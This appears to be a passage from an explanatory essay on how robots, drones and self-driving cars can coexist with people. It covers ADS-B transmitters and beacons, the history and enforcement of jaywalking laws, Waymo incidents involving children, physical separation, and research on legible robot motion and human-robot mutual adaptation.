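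The places where the FAA would require drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast are also open to question. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that population density is a reasonable guide to how many people a falling drone might hurt, but a poor guide to how likely it is to meet another aircraft. Crop dusters, for example, fly low in places where hardly anyone lives. CSIS recommends requiring independent detection wherever drones have a meaningful chance of meeting non-broadcasting aircraft, along with a long-term effort to get more aircraft to broadcast.

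### Missing, broken and switched-off transmitters

Some aircraft will not broadcast their position, whatever the right-of-way rule requires. According to AOPA, at least 17,000 crewed aircraft in the US, such as gliders and balloons, have no electrical system and so cannot run ordinary ADS-B Out equipment. The FAA can let aircraft on sensitive police, intelligence or defence missions switch it off. Congress has also barred the agency from requiring it on some military aircraft, including fighters and bombers.

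A working transmitter's signal may not reach the drone. Hills block it at low altitude. When the FAA tested portable transmitters in 2024, it found that where the pilot mounted the transmitter, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built could each weaken a signal sent from inside the cockpit, and that these losses could multiply. For example, if each halved the signal's power, an eighth would remain. Radio range in open air falls with the square root of power, so a drone that could have detected the aircraft from three miles away would detect it from just over one. In the head-on example above, the drone would have about 16 seconds to react instead of 44.

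AOPA wants a receiver on every drone because the portable transmitters that the FAA proposes would send signals only to other aircraft. Some drone operators might rely instead on data relayed from ADS-B ground stations, and they would miss those signals. Jamming or faking GPS signals could also disrupt every transmitter in an area at once. FAA officials told GAO that cameras, microphones and radar would still work then, which is a strong reason to have them.

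If a pilot's transmitter fails in flight, she would presumably lose her right of way without knowing it. Most people who answered the FAA's question about this wanted the device to warn her. The Air Line Pilots Association agreed but said alerts could distract pilots or become so frequent that pilots ignore them. It also worried that pilots could become less careful about looking out for traffic when the device appears to be working. Even a perfect warning would not let the pilot see the drones, so she might have to climb above their usual 400-foot ceiling or land.

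### When most people carry a device

Devices like these can reduce the average risk and still leave some people much worse off. Take an invented example in which everybody starts with a risk of 1. Then 90% of people begin carrying a device that cuts their own risk to 0.2. Machines come to rely on it, which raises the risk for everyone else to 5. The average is now

(0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 5) = 0.68

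A regulator who looked only at the 32% improvement in the average would miss that one person in ten suffers five times as much harm as before, and that this tenth of the population suffers about three-quarters of the remaining harm.

The result depends heavily on how many people carry the device and on whether machines still detect everyone else as well as before. If the machines do, the risk for people without a device stays at 1.

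| Share carrying a device | Average risk if machines rely on it | Average risk if machines still detect everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.60 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 1.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If machines rely on the device and fewer than about 83% of people carry it, the average risk is higher than it was at the start. Requiring everyone to carry one would not quite solve this, because devices break. If everyone had one but 2% were not working, the average risk would be 0.30, about 50% higher than if every device worked.

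In this example, relying on the device never makes people safer than continuing to detect everyone. Companies would rely on it to save money and time, since they could leave out expensive sensors and run their machines faster. They would lose most of those savings if the machines still had to detect people who don't have the device.

For instance, suppose a parked van would hide a pedestrian from an approaching car until she was 8 m away. If the car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², it can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at about 15 mph or less. A beacon on someone behind the van would let the car detect them and slow down further or wait. But if the car detects no beacon, it can safely pass at 30 mph only if everyone who might be there has a working one. If a child without a beacon could run out, the car still has to pass at about 15 mph, so beacons protect the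 people who carry them but don't make the journey quicker.

Likewise, a drone that has to avoid silent gliders must carry the camera or microphones anyway, and must be able to dodge at the distance from which they can detect a glider. ADS-B In then mainly warns it earlier of other aircraft, so it can turn more gently. This is useful, but worth much less to a drone company than permission to leave off the other sensors.

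### Cost and privacy

Nassif puts the cost of ADS-B Out at roughly $2,000 to $5,000 for an aircraft with an electrical system. A portable transmitter should cost less. The FAA previously wrote a standard for a simpler device, the Traffic Awareness Beacon System, but told GAO that no manufacturer had produced it, partly because of the cost of development. A new attempt may go better. Wing pointed to an existing portable device, SkyEcho, and some companies and groups told the FAA that products could reach the US market within months of a new standard.

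AOPA wants the FAA to delay any rule that depends on portable transmitters until pilots can buy them. It also wants the FAA to help pay for them, as it did with rebates before its ADS-B mandate took effect in 2020. AOPA argues that drone companies should pay for detecting silent aircraft because the companies are newcomers and owners of crewed aircraft have already had to buy a lot of expensive equipment. The FAA noted that commenters who opposed new equipment for pilots had not offered solutions to the practical problems others raised.

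Some pilots would object even to a free transmitter. ADS-B is unencrypted, so anyone with a receiver can follow an aircraft, and enthusiasts often put the data online. A pilots' representative told GAO that members feared the FAA or the police would use the data to enforce noise rules. In 2024 Congress barred the FAA from opening a non-criminal investigation based solely on ADS-B data, but a neighbour or an employer can still look up where a pilot went.

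Devices could reveal less about their owners. A drone needs data on an aircraft's position and movement, but not on who owns it. The FAA already runs a programme that lets pilots broadcast a substitute identity, and a portable transmitter could change its identifier on every flight. This would help only partly, because if an anonymous signal leaves the same private airstrip every Saturday, people nearby will probably know whose it is. Recording office workers so that software can learn from them raises a similar problem.

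### Vests in warehouses and beacons on streets

Wearable devices work better in a warehouse, where the employer controls who comes in. In January 2019 TechCrunch reported on a vest that Amazon had developed for workers who enter the areas where its robots move shelves, for example to pick up a fallen item. Workers previously had to mark out where they would be working so that the software could route robots around the area. The vest signals the wearer's location to the robots, so they could detect a worker from further away and change their routes without her marking anything. The robots also kept their own obstacle detection.

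The vest avoids most of the difficulties with the drone rule. Amazon buys the vests, can check that they work, and can refuse entry to anyone without one. A missing signal is therefore much more likely to mean that nobody is there. The worker wears the vest at work, for a specific task, and it saves her a step. But an employer could use the signal to track how long each job takes, so limits on what the employer records still matter. The wireless beacons suggested for construction workers would have similar advantages, at least on sites that keep the public out.

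Streets have none of these controls. Companies have worked on beacons for cyclists for years, and in 2018 the bicycle maker Trek and the software company Tome announced a project with help from Ford to warn drivers of bicycles nearby. A demonstration can show that a car receives the warning, but to find out whether fewer cyclists get hurt, researchers would need a great many encounters between equipped bicycles and equipped cars, which are rare in the early years. If 10% of cyclists and 10% of cars have the equipment, and they meet at random, both are equipped in only 1% of encounters. A robotaxi company could equip its whole fleet, which would raise the share to 10% for its own cars.

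Using phones as beacons would spread the technology faster, but their positions are not very precise. According to the US government's GPS website, smartphones are typically accurate to within about 4.9 m under an open sky, and less accurate near tall buildings. Since a traffic lane is often about 3.5 m wide, a car might be unable to tell whether a cyclist was in front of it or on a path beside the road. It would also receive signals from people in cafés and upstairs flats. If it braked for all of them it would hardly move, so it would still need its cameras and lidar to work out which signals mattered.

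Robotaxis already do fairly well without transponders, beacons or vests, as Waymo's record with cyclists and pedestrians shows. Beacons might still prevent some of the remaining crashes, especially when a van or a building hides someone from the car's sensors. They could help more with ordinary cars, whose drivers fail to notice cyclists in plain view.

Cyclists who object to beacons mostly worry about what happens once the devices become common. An insurer or a court might then hold a cyclist without one partly to blame for being hit, even if she was riding legally with her lights on. Children, visitors and people with a flat phone battery would be in the same position. The partial adoption example suggests that the physical danger could also grow if carmakers began to rely on beacons. Regulators could prevent this by testing automated cars only against cyclists and pedestrians who carry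 no device. Companies could then use beacons as extra information, but not to make up for poor sensors.

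## Changing behaviour and space: traffic rules, training and separation

A beacon shows where a person is but not what she will do next. Traffic rules narrow that down without any equipment. Most pedestrians wait at a red signal, so a driver with a green light can cross the junction at 30 mph instead of creeping through. However, some people will always break the rules, and others cannot follow them.

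### Conventions that make traffic possible

Traffic already depends on people being predictable. Two cars travelling in opposite directions at 60 mph on a country road close at 120 mph and may pass within two metres of each other. If one swerved at the last moment, neither the drivers nor a computer could prevent a crash. Both drivers accept this risk because each expects the other to stay on their own side of the road.

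Unwritten conventions help too. Brooks writes that on a dark, narrow country road he would climb into the bushes if necessary to let a car pass, because he couldn't tell whether its driver had seen him. In a city, pedestrians deal with drivers all the time and mostly know what to expect. Scientific American describes residents of Rome calmly crossing through traffic that makes visitors hesitate and then dash.

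Asking people to learn how to behave around self-driving cars therefore seems less strange than Ng's critics suggested. People already follow many such conventions, and cars that run the same software behave alike, so people might learn to predict them faster than they learn to predict thousands of different drivers. Maya Pindeus, whose start-up models pedestrian behaviour, told the Los Angeles Times about public awareness campaigns that Germany and Austria ran in the 1960s. German pedestrian deaths fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016, though cars, roads and medicine also changed a great deal in that time.

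Some conventions are much easier to maintain than others. Once everybody else drives on the right, a driver keeps right for her own safety and would do so without any police. But a pedestrian who sees an empty road saves time by ignoring a ban on crossing mid-block. A machine can therefore rely on people to follow the first kind of rule far more than the second.

### Two thousand violations a day

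Suppose pedestrians break the rules in one crossing out of 50, and a robotaxi fleet meets 100,000 crossings a day. The fleet then meets 2,000 violations a day. Cars that assumed pedestrians would obey the rules, and failed to stop for one violator in 100, would hit 20 people a day. Cars that prepared for violations, and failed only one time in a million, would hit someone about once every 500 days. The first kind of car would be as safe as the second only if pedestrians broke the rules in no more than one crossing out of 500,000. They would have to break the rules 10,000 times less often, and it is hard to imagine a campaign that could achieve that.

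Following the rules still saves time, mostly because of the 98% of crossings where people already do. If nobody waited for signals, cars would have to slow down at every crossing. Improving compliance further would save much less time. If each violation delays a car by five seconds, halving violations would save the fleet 83 minutes a day, or a twentieth of a second per crossing.

Streetsblog USA's *Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame "Jaywalkers"* objected in 2018 that intersections usually count as legal crossings even without painted lines or traffic lights. Software that relies on those lines or lights to find pedestrians could miss people who are crossing legally.

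### How jaywalking became an offence

American rules against crossing mid-block are about a century old, and pedestrians did not ask for them. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) explains that most city people once saw the street as open to anyone, including children at play, who did not endanger or obstruct others. When cars began killing people in large numbers, many residents wanted to restrict the cars. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions to require a device on every car that would shut off the engine at 25 mph. Local automotive interests ran a well-funded campaign against the plan, and voters rejected it.

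Norton argues that this fight convinced the industry it had to change what people thought streets were for. Laws alone had not worked. Most pedestrians ignored painted crosswalks, and police in Kansas City relaxed enforcement after women used their parasols on the officers. Motoring groups turned to ridicule. They promoted "jaywalker" as a name for anyone who crossed in the wrong place, "jay" being slang for a country bumpkin. Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining that cutting corners had been fine when horses pulled the traffic. At a New York safety parade, a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

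Carmakers also influenced the news. Their trade association gave newspapers blank accident forms, decided from the completed ones who was to blame, and sent the papers its statistics. George Graham, who led the effort, had announced before the first forms came back that pedestrians were usually at fault. By November 1924, a New York traffic magistrate was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70% to 90% of accidents.

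Other cities copied the Los Angeles traffic ordinance, which took effect in January 1925. A commission dominated by automotive groups had hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft it. The ordinance required downtown pedestrians to keep to crosswalks and obey signals. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders so that bystanders would laugh at them, and a year later a reporter found that people had learned to obey the signals. In return, the ordinance let pedestrians stop cars at crossings without signals by raising a hand, but hardly anyone dared to because they did not believe the cars would stop. A robotaxi that reliably stops would give pedestrians something close to the right to cross that the ordinance promised them.

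Norton brought this history into the debate over self-driving cars in 2018, when he told the Los Angeles Times that manufacturers had lobbied for jaywalking laws largely to head off strict speed limits and other rules that might have hurt sales. Those motives don't settle whether the laws are good, since an industry can lobby for a sensible rule. But "be lawful" is harder to present as a neutral request when an earlier car industry helped to write the law.

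### Looser laws in California and New York

California and New York City have recently moved in the opposite direction. Under California's reform, police may stop someone for an illegal crossing only if a reasonably careful person would realise there was an immediate danger of a collision, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2147* (2022). The law took effect in January 2023. One of its authors, Phil Ting, told LAist that crossing mid-street is still technically illegal. New York City went further in October 2024 and made it legal to cross outside a crosswalk or against the light, as Marcelo (2024) reported in *Crossing against the light?*

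California's test may suit automated cars better than the old rule did. Police can still act against someone who steps out when a car is too close to stop, but not against someone who crosses with plenty of room. Companies cannot rely on even that restriction in Britain, which has no jaywalking offence, as Tranter points out in *The car made pedestrians second-class citizens*. Tranter also quotes a driverless-car company's remark that London has "seven times more jaywalkers than San Francisco".

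California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the best argument against loosening the law when he vetoed an earlier version of the bill in 2021. He wrote that 63% of the state's fatal pedestrian crashes over five years had resulted from pedestrians acting against traffic controls or safety laws. All of those crashes happened while the stricter law was in force, so the figure is evidence that such crossings are dangerous but not that fines prevent them.

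Since the reforms, pedestrian deaths have risen in some states and fallen in others. The table uses state counts from *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) and adds Virginia and Nevada, which loosened their laws in 2021. The first column of deaths covers the last full year before each reform.

| State | Deaths before | Deaths in 2025 | Change | US change over the same period |
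|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1,208 (2022) | 828 | −31% | −13% |
| New York | 317 (2023) | 220 | −31% | −10% |
| Virginia | 114 (2020) | 139 | +22% | 0% |
| Nevada | 82 (2020) | 112 | +37% | 0% |

These are raw counts, and the 2025 figures are preliminary. New York's reform covered only the city, the pandemic affected travel in 2020, and most of California's decline came in 2025, two years after its law changed. The reforms may have had little effect in either direction. *These U.S. Communities Are Making Safety Progress After Jaywalking Reform* (Streetsblog USA, 2022) cites one observer who said most Virginians probably did not know the law had changed.

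No proper test of the safety effects of California's jaywalking reform has appeared yet. *Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, 2026) covers crashes only up to 2022, just before the reform. The University of California's transport institute lists a separate project, *Evaluating the Safety Effects of Decriminalizing Jaywalking on California Streets*, as still in progress.

### Who gets the tickets

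Police fine so few people for jaywalking that the fines can hardly change behaviour. New York's police issued 786 pedestrian-related summonses in the first half of 2024, according to Michigan Public (2024). If 8 million New Yorkers each crossed illegally just once a week, that would be one summons for every 265,000 illegal crossings. With so many offenders, officers have wide discretion over whom to stop, and the people they stop are disproportionately Black or Hispanic.

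| City | Group | Share of population | Share of tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2023 | Black and Hispanic | 55% | 92% |
| Sacramento, 2016 | Black | 15% | 48% |
| Los Angeles | Black | 9% | 31% |

New York's ticket figure comes from West Side Spirit's *Jaywalking No Longer a Crime in NYC* and covers the 463 summonses for which the person's race was known. Planetizen (2020) gives the city's population share. The Sacramento figures come from the Assembly Committee on Transportation, and the Los Angeles figures come from CalMatters' *California's jaywalking laws need to be walked back* (2021).

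Population is an imperfect benchmark, because people in some neighbourhoods have more reason to cross mid-block. Santos and colleagues think street design probably drives the disparities, since poorer areas often have wide main roads and few crosswalks. If so, residents are paying fines because of how others designed their streets. Stops can also be deadly. In 2020 police in San Clemente stopped Kurt Andras Reinhold, a Black father of two, for jaywalking and fatally shot him as they subdued him.

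Stricter enforcement on behalf of automated cars would probably fall on the same people. Streetsblog USA quoted a CNN article that raised the possibility of fitting the cars with facial recognition to identify violators. Police officers would then no longer choose whom to ticket, but people in places with few crosswalks would still get more of the tickets, and the cars would identify everyone they passed.

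### People who cannot comply

Enforcement also does nothing about people who can't follow the rules or have good reason to break them. A man with dementia may walk into the road without realising it, and a woman running from an attacker may not wait for the signal. Even Washington's traffic director in 1925, who hoped that jaywalkers would "land in jail", excluded emergencies from his definition of jaywalking.

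Drunk pedestrians are a larger group. Jackson and colleagues found that in 2024, 30% to 38% of fatal pedestrian crashes in each age band between 16 and 64 involved a pedestrian with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%, the usual US limit for drivers. They chose to drink, but they may be unable to judge a gap in traffic at the kerb. It is still much better for everyone else that they walk home than drive.

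Others break the rules because they are slow. California allows pedestrians to start crossing during the countdown if they finish before it ends. Suppose a street is 15 m wide and the countdown has 12 seconds left. Someone who walks at 1.4 m/s gets across in 11 seconds. Someone with a bad hip who walks at half that speed needs 21 seconds, so she is still in the road for nine seconds after the countdown ends. A car that started moving as soon as its light turned green would be safe only if she walked faster than she can.

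Small children are the hardest case, because adults cannot expect them to remember a rule when it matters. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. The NTSB found that she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. She was outside a crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). The robotaxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and she stood up and walked to the pavement. Waymo said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, as KQED reported in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

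The crosswalk and the guard did not help because the child didn't use them. Fast braking limited the harm, although 17 mph may have been too fast beside double-parked cars at drop-off time. Ng had used drivers' caution around school buses as an example of how well people adapt, but federal regulators were already investigating Waymo's cars for failing to stop for them.

In a second case, the child was already in a crosswalk. On the morning of 28 August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with his two-year-old daughter when she fell. Fisher said that a Waymo waiting at a stop sign had begun to move just as she stumbled (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell*). He rushed between her and the car with her stroller, and the car stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. He believed the car could easily have killed her. Waymo said that its car had detected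 the pedestrians and stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

Fisher agreed that the car seemed to have detected them and had displayed a signal that it was yielding, but he did not wait to see whether it would stop. Her father had only a moment to decide, and few parents would have trusted the display. Waymo may still be right that the girl was never in danger, since a 13-foot gap suggests the car had room to spare. No traffic rule could have stopped her from falling or him from jumping in, so the car has to cope with both.

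### Training people who work near robots

Employers can ask more of people than cities can, because they choose who works near a robot and can train them before they start. Workers must typically stay outside a marked area while the robot is running, enter only through the gate, and cut the power and lock it off before clearing a jam. Training also corrects natural mistakes, such as leaning across a robot arm that is standing still but may only be waiting for its next signal.

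A rule like locking off the power is almost certain to work when people follow it, but it takes time. Suppose the procedure takes five minutes and the jam takes 20 seconds to clear. With six jams a shift, a careful worker loses half an hour, and if her manager is counting parts, she will be tempted to reach in while the arm is paused. Safety engineers therefore usually prefer physical guards to training where they can use them. A better feeder that jams once a shift would also make the rule much easier to follow.

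Training can also shift blame. Norton writes that the motoring groups of the 1920s took their idea of ridiculing pedestrians from factory safety posters featuring Otto Nobetter, a foolish worker who maimed himself every week. New compensation laws had just made employers responsible for industrial accidents, and the posters were meant to shift some of that responsibility back to the workers. An employer that trains people to work around a badly designed robot cell may be doing something similar.

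### Fences, robot-only zones and dedicated lanes

A fence lets a robot run at full speed, because people can enter only through a gate, and opening it stops the robot. But the fence also keeps workers from reaching in to hold a part or straighten a cable.

Whether a fence is worthwhile depends mainly on how often people need to go inside it. Suppose an unfenced robot arm averages 60% of the speed of a fenced one, and each entry stops the fenced arm for two minutes. The fenced arm produces more as long as workers enter fewer than 12 times an hour. A fence therefore suits a cell that welds the same part all day, but not one where somebody has to fit a cable every three minutes. The fence also takes up floor space, and the factory may have to move it whenever the product changes.

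Robot-only zones apply the same idea to a larger area, such as the part of a warehouse where robots carry shelves. One system can direct every robot there, so it sets where each will go next and has very little to predict. The drawback is that the robots must stop or keep clear when a person has to enter.

On public roads, a dedicated lane would let automated cars follow one another closely, since each would respond and brake in a known way, but it would take space from everyone else. Suppose a city reserves one of three lanes for automated cars when they make up 10% of traffic. The other two lanes must then carry the remaining 90%, so each carries 35% more cars than before, while the reserved lane carries less than a third of its former traffic. Traffic is split evenly across the lanes only once a third of the cars are automated. Robotaxis also have to leave the lane to pick people up at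 the kerb, where they meet most pedestrians.

Separating pedestrians from cars can benefit both pedestrians and drivers. In the 1920s Los Angeles voters approved money for pedestrian tunnels to protect children walking to school, and the local automobile club, which had proposed the bond issue, chose the first 40 sites. The club's E. B. Lefferts said the tunnels also sped up the traffic above. More often, separation makes pedestrians walk further. If a barrier forces someone to use a crossing 150 m away to reach a shop directly opposite, she walks an extra 300 m, which takes about three and a half minutes at 1.4 m/s. Someone who walks at half that speed needs an extra seven minutes and may decide not to go.

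Even a road that bans pedestrians will have some people on it. US interstates and freeways generally exclude them, yet 16.6% of the pedestrians killed in 2024 died there, according to Jackson and colleagues. Those killed on such roads include stranded motorists who had left their cars, construction workers, tow-truck drivers and emergency crews. Many of them had no choice but to be there, so a self-driving lorry on a freeway must still be able to detect people on foot.

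## When people and machines adapt to each other

A person and a robot carrying a table that neither can carry alone must keep adjusting to each other. Traffic rules and fences don't help them, because these settle in advance who keeps out of whose way. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) describe what such joint work requires in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. The partners must agree, usually without saying so, to work together. They need some shared knowledge of the task, and each must be able to redirect the other when priorities change. They also need mutual predictability, meaning each can predict the other's actions well enough to plan its own.

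People learn to predict each other through long experience of working together, and organisations with high staff turnover rely on fixed procedures instead. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on his hazard lights to warn others that he is no longer predictable. Machines have often been hard for people to predict. Klein and colleagues describe airline pilots who could not work out what their flight-management computer was doing, why, or what it would do next.

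Making a machine more adaptable can make this worse. If software keeps changing to suit an operator's working style, she can't be sure what she is adapting to, so she has less reason to change her own habits. Klein and colleagues concluded that agents should conform to their operators' needs and not the reverse. They wanted both sides to be predictable but the machine to do most of the adapting. They based this on cases such as cockpit automation, not on experiments comparing the alternatives.

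Designers still get similar advice. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen guidelines, including that machines should defer to people. Twenty-one practitioners tried out successive drafts, so designers can evidently use the guidelines, but nobody measured whether the guidelines made teams work better.

### Machines that people can read

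A robot can help its partner by moving in a way that makes its goal clear, but *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that this can make its path less predictable.

A robot can make its goal much clearer by taking a slightly longer path. Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart, and a robot hand starts 60 cm back from the point midway between them. An observer who expects short paths judges the goal by the hand's remaining distance to each cup, halving a cup's odds for every extra 2 cm. If the hand heads straight for the right-hand cup, then halfway there it is 30.4 cm from that cup and 33.5 cm from the other, so she gives the right-hand cup a 75% chance. If the hand has swung 10 cm further to the right by then, the distances are 30.4 cm and 39.1 cm, and she gives it a 95% chance. The detour adds only about 3 cm to the whole reach.

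Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a person and a two-armed robot called HERB. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew which object the hand was going for, and earlier correct guesses earned higher scores. The movements designed to be legible averaged 6.75 and the direct ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. Other viewers rated how well each movement matched their expectations. The direct path got higher ratings for the dot and the person, but not for HERB.

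To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object. Each had a different reason for the path they imagined. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. Building a robot that moves as people expect is hard when their expectations differ, unless the robot can learn something about the person watching.

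Too much exaggeration in a robot's motion is confusing, so Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far a path could depart from the expected one in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013). Viewers who saw the first half of a wildly exaggerated reach were less confident about its goal than viewers of a moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was reaching for neither object. Within such limits, readable motion seems to help in real work as well as in videos. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that it improved performance in a physical task and made people more trusting or comfortable.

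A car has fewer ways to move expressively, but pedestrians can learn a lot from how it brakes. In *Gentlemen on the Road*, Lee, Rhee and colleagues (2020) had 37 people in virtual-reality headsets walk over a zebra crossing with no traffic signal. The approaching car braked sharply, braked gently or did not yield at all. The table shows their average crossing times.

| Vehicle | Did not yield | Braked gently | Braked sharply |
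|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10.6 s | 9.7 s | 8.5 s |
| Medium | 9.6 s | 9.1 s | 9.0 s |
| Small | 10.0 s | 8.9 s | 8.4 s |

People crossed fastest when the vehicle braked sharply, and sharp braking made the most difference with large vehicles. In interviews, they said yielding and size both affected their decisions. But individual crossing times varied by several seconds, so the smaller differences in the table may mean little. The virtual cars also never exceeded 12 mph, and participants had 20 seconds to reach a virtual coin on the far side, which may have made them bolder than they would be on a street.

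Designers can also fit lights or displays that show what the car is about to do. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which pedestrians felt safer around vehicles that had them. But a display works only for people who are looking at it, and pedestrians rarely look at a car until it does something alarming, such as failing to slow down. If several people are waiting at the kerb, a message that the car is yielding may not make clear which of them it is yielding to. Braking is also better evidence than a light, because a faulty car could show the light and keep coming. The father who ran in front of a Waymo in San Francisco had seen its yielding signal but did not rely on it.

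### Carrying a table with a robot

A person who can read a machine's intentions still has to decide whether to go along with them. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) designed a robot that estimates how willing she is to do so. In their example, a person and a robot called HERB carry a table out of a room. The job goes better if HERB faces the door, because its forward sensor can then see the exit, but the person doesn't know this and may turn the table the other way. If HERB always gives in, the team ends up with the worse arrangement. If it always insists, she may stop trusting it.

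When the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move. The model assumes that on the next turn the person switches to the robot's strategy with probability α, which Nikolaidis and colleagues call her adaptability. The robot doesn't know α, so it considers five possible values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and starts by treating them as equally likely. It then updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

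P(α | she insists) ∝ P(α) × (1 − α)

P(α | she switches) ∝ P(α) × α

The robot initially estimates a 50% chance that she will switch. If she insists once, the estimate falls to 25%, and if she insists again, it falls to 17%. If she switches the first time, it rises to 75%.

The robot also has to decide when to stop insisting. Suppose the better arrangement is worth 20 points and the other 15, and each turn of delay costs 10% of the value. Giving in now is worth 15 points. If p is the chance that she will switch, insisting for one more turn and then giving in if necessary is worth

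0.9 × (15 + 5p)

This is more than 15 only if p is above one third, so in this simplified version the robot insists when p is 50% and gives in after a single refusal.

The real planner looks further ahead and bases its estimate on the last three turns. It needs all three because people sometimes change their minds and then change back. In a pilot study with 30 people, a version that remembered only one turn got stuck in 23% of cases. The person and the robot kept switching strategies at the same time, like two people trying to pass in a corridor. When someone went back to her original strategy, the robot wrongly counted this as adapting to its own.

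For the main experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited people online and kept the 69 who initially preferred the arrangement that was worse for the robot. One group worked with a fixed robot, which never changed its strategy, so everyone had to adopt it. A second group worked with the adaptive robot. A third group swapped roles with the robot in a training round so that it could learn their preference. Of the people with the adaptive robot, 57% adopted its strategy, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference. People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one, though they were not significantly more satisfied with the teamwork. A fifth of those with the fixed robot criticised its behaviour.

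Participants in this experiment clicked buttons and watched videos rather than lifting a real table, so they didn't risk straining their backs or scratching a door frame. The researchers had also decided which arrangement was better, and had described the starting position in a way that made the other arrangement look closer. The 57% therefore shows that many people will go along with a persistent robot, but not that they would have agreed with it if they had known its reasons.

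*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, a 2025 scoping review, classifies the table-carrying work as two-way adaptation. Either side can change its strategy, but the robot always starts by aiming for the result it rates best and gives that up only when the person seems unlikely to change strategy.

### What people learn from a robot that gives in

People who had refused to adapt learned that refusing worked. In a second experiment, 43 people carried the table again after the robot's estimate of them had been reset. Those who had held out the first time now trusted the robot more, but they were also more confident that they could do the job their own way, and only 13% of them switched to its strategy. At the start, people who trusted the robot more and were less sure of themselves were the most likely to go along with it.

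In a third experiment, 58 people carried the table and then passed the robot in a hallway, where it always tried to take the side they preferred. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% did so again in the hallway. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Of those who had given way with the table, half gave way again. Behaviour in the first task only weakly predicted behaviour in the second, but the comments suggest that some people had learned how to make the robot give way, much as some drivers say they do with cautious robotaxis.

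A robot can also talk. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) repeated the online task with 151 people. When the robot was silent, 60% adopted its strategy. When it could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task," 79% did, but the difference was not statistically significant. When it could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise," everyone complied, and trust in the robot was about the same as when it was silent.

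The claim to know best annoyed some people. One wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me." The researchers then dropped "I think" with 52 people, and 90% adapted, but again the improvement was not significant and several people still did not believe the robot. The plain instruction, which gave no reason, got the best compliance. In earlier driving research that the researchers cite, reasons worked better than announcements alone. A driver who hears that there is an obstacle ahead can look up and see it, whereas people in the table task could not check whether the robot was right.

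A robot that shows people its limitations may be more honest than one that claims to know best. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a robot that repeatedly helps a person clear a table but may knock a bin off the edge when it reaches for a bottle. The robot lets this happen early on so that the person learns to move the bin. She adapts to a limitation she has seen for herself, though a few cups are spilled in the process.

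*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarizes experiments on handling objects, moving past people and sharing control of a robot. Teams performed significantly better when person and robot adapted to each other than when only the robot adapted, and trust was comparable. But "better" depends on the goal the researchers gave the robot, which matters most when the machine is supposed to serve one person. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applies the method to a robotic arm that a user steers, and suggests powered wheelchairs as another use. A woman who steers her wheelchair down the longer of two corridors may have misjudged the distance, or she may like the view. A chair that scored routes only by length would treat both as mistakes to correct.

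### Learning to cook with unfamiliar partners

The table-carrying robot began with a model of how people adapt. Many AI agents instead learn by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explained why this works for competitive games such as Go but can fail in teamwork. If an agent plans for the strongest possible opponent, a human opponent's mistakes can only help it. In one of their examples, the agent gets 7 points instead of the expected 3. In the cooperative version, the agent picks a move that would earn 8 points if its partner replied perfectly, but the human replies differently and they get 1, the worst possible result.

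They tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it in a dish for 20 points. Suppose the human is standing near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The fastest plan is for the human to add the onion while the agent serves the soup. If the human reaches for a dish instead, an agent that assumes perfect play keeps heading for a dish as well, so the pot stays unfilled.

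The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained one model to imitate half of this play and a second model to imitate the rest. One agent practised with the first model, while others practised only with copies of themselves or a group of similar agents. All of them then cooked with the second model, which stood in for a person. The agents that had never practised with a human model did drastically worse with it than with agents like themselves, with whom they had scored very well. The agent that had practised with the first model did much better.

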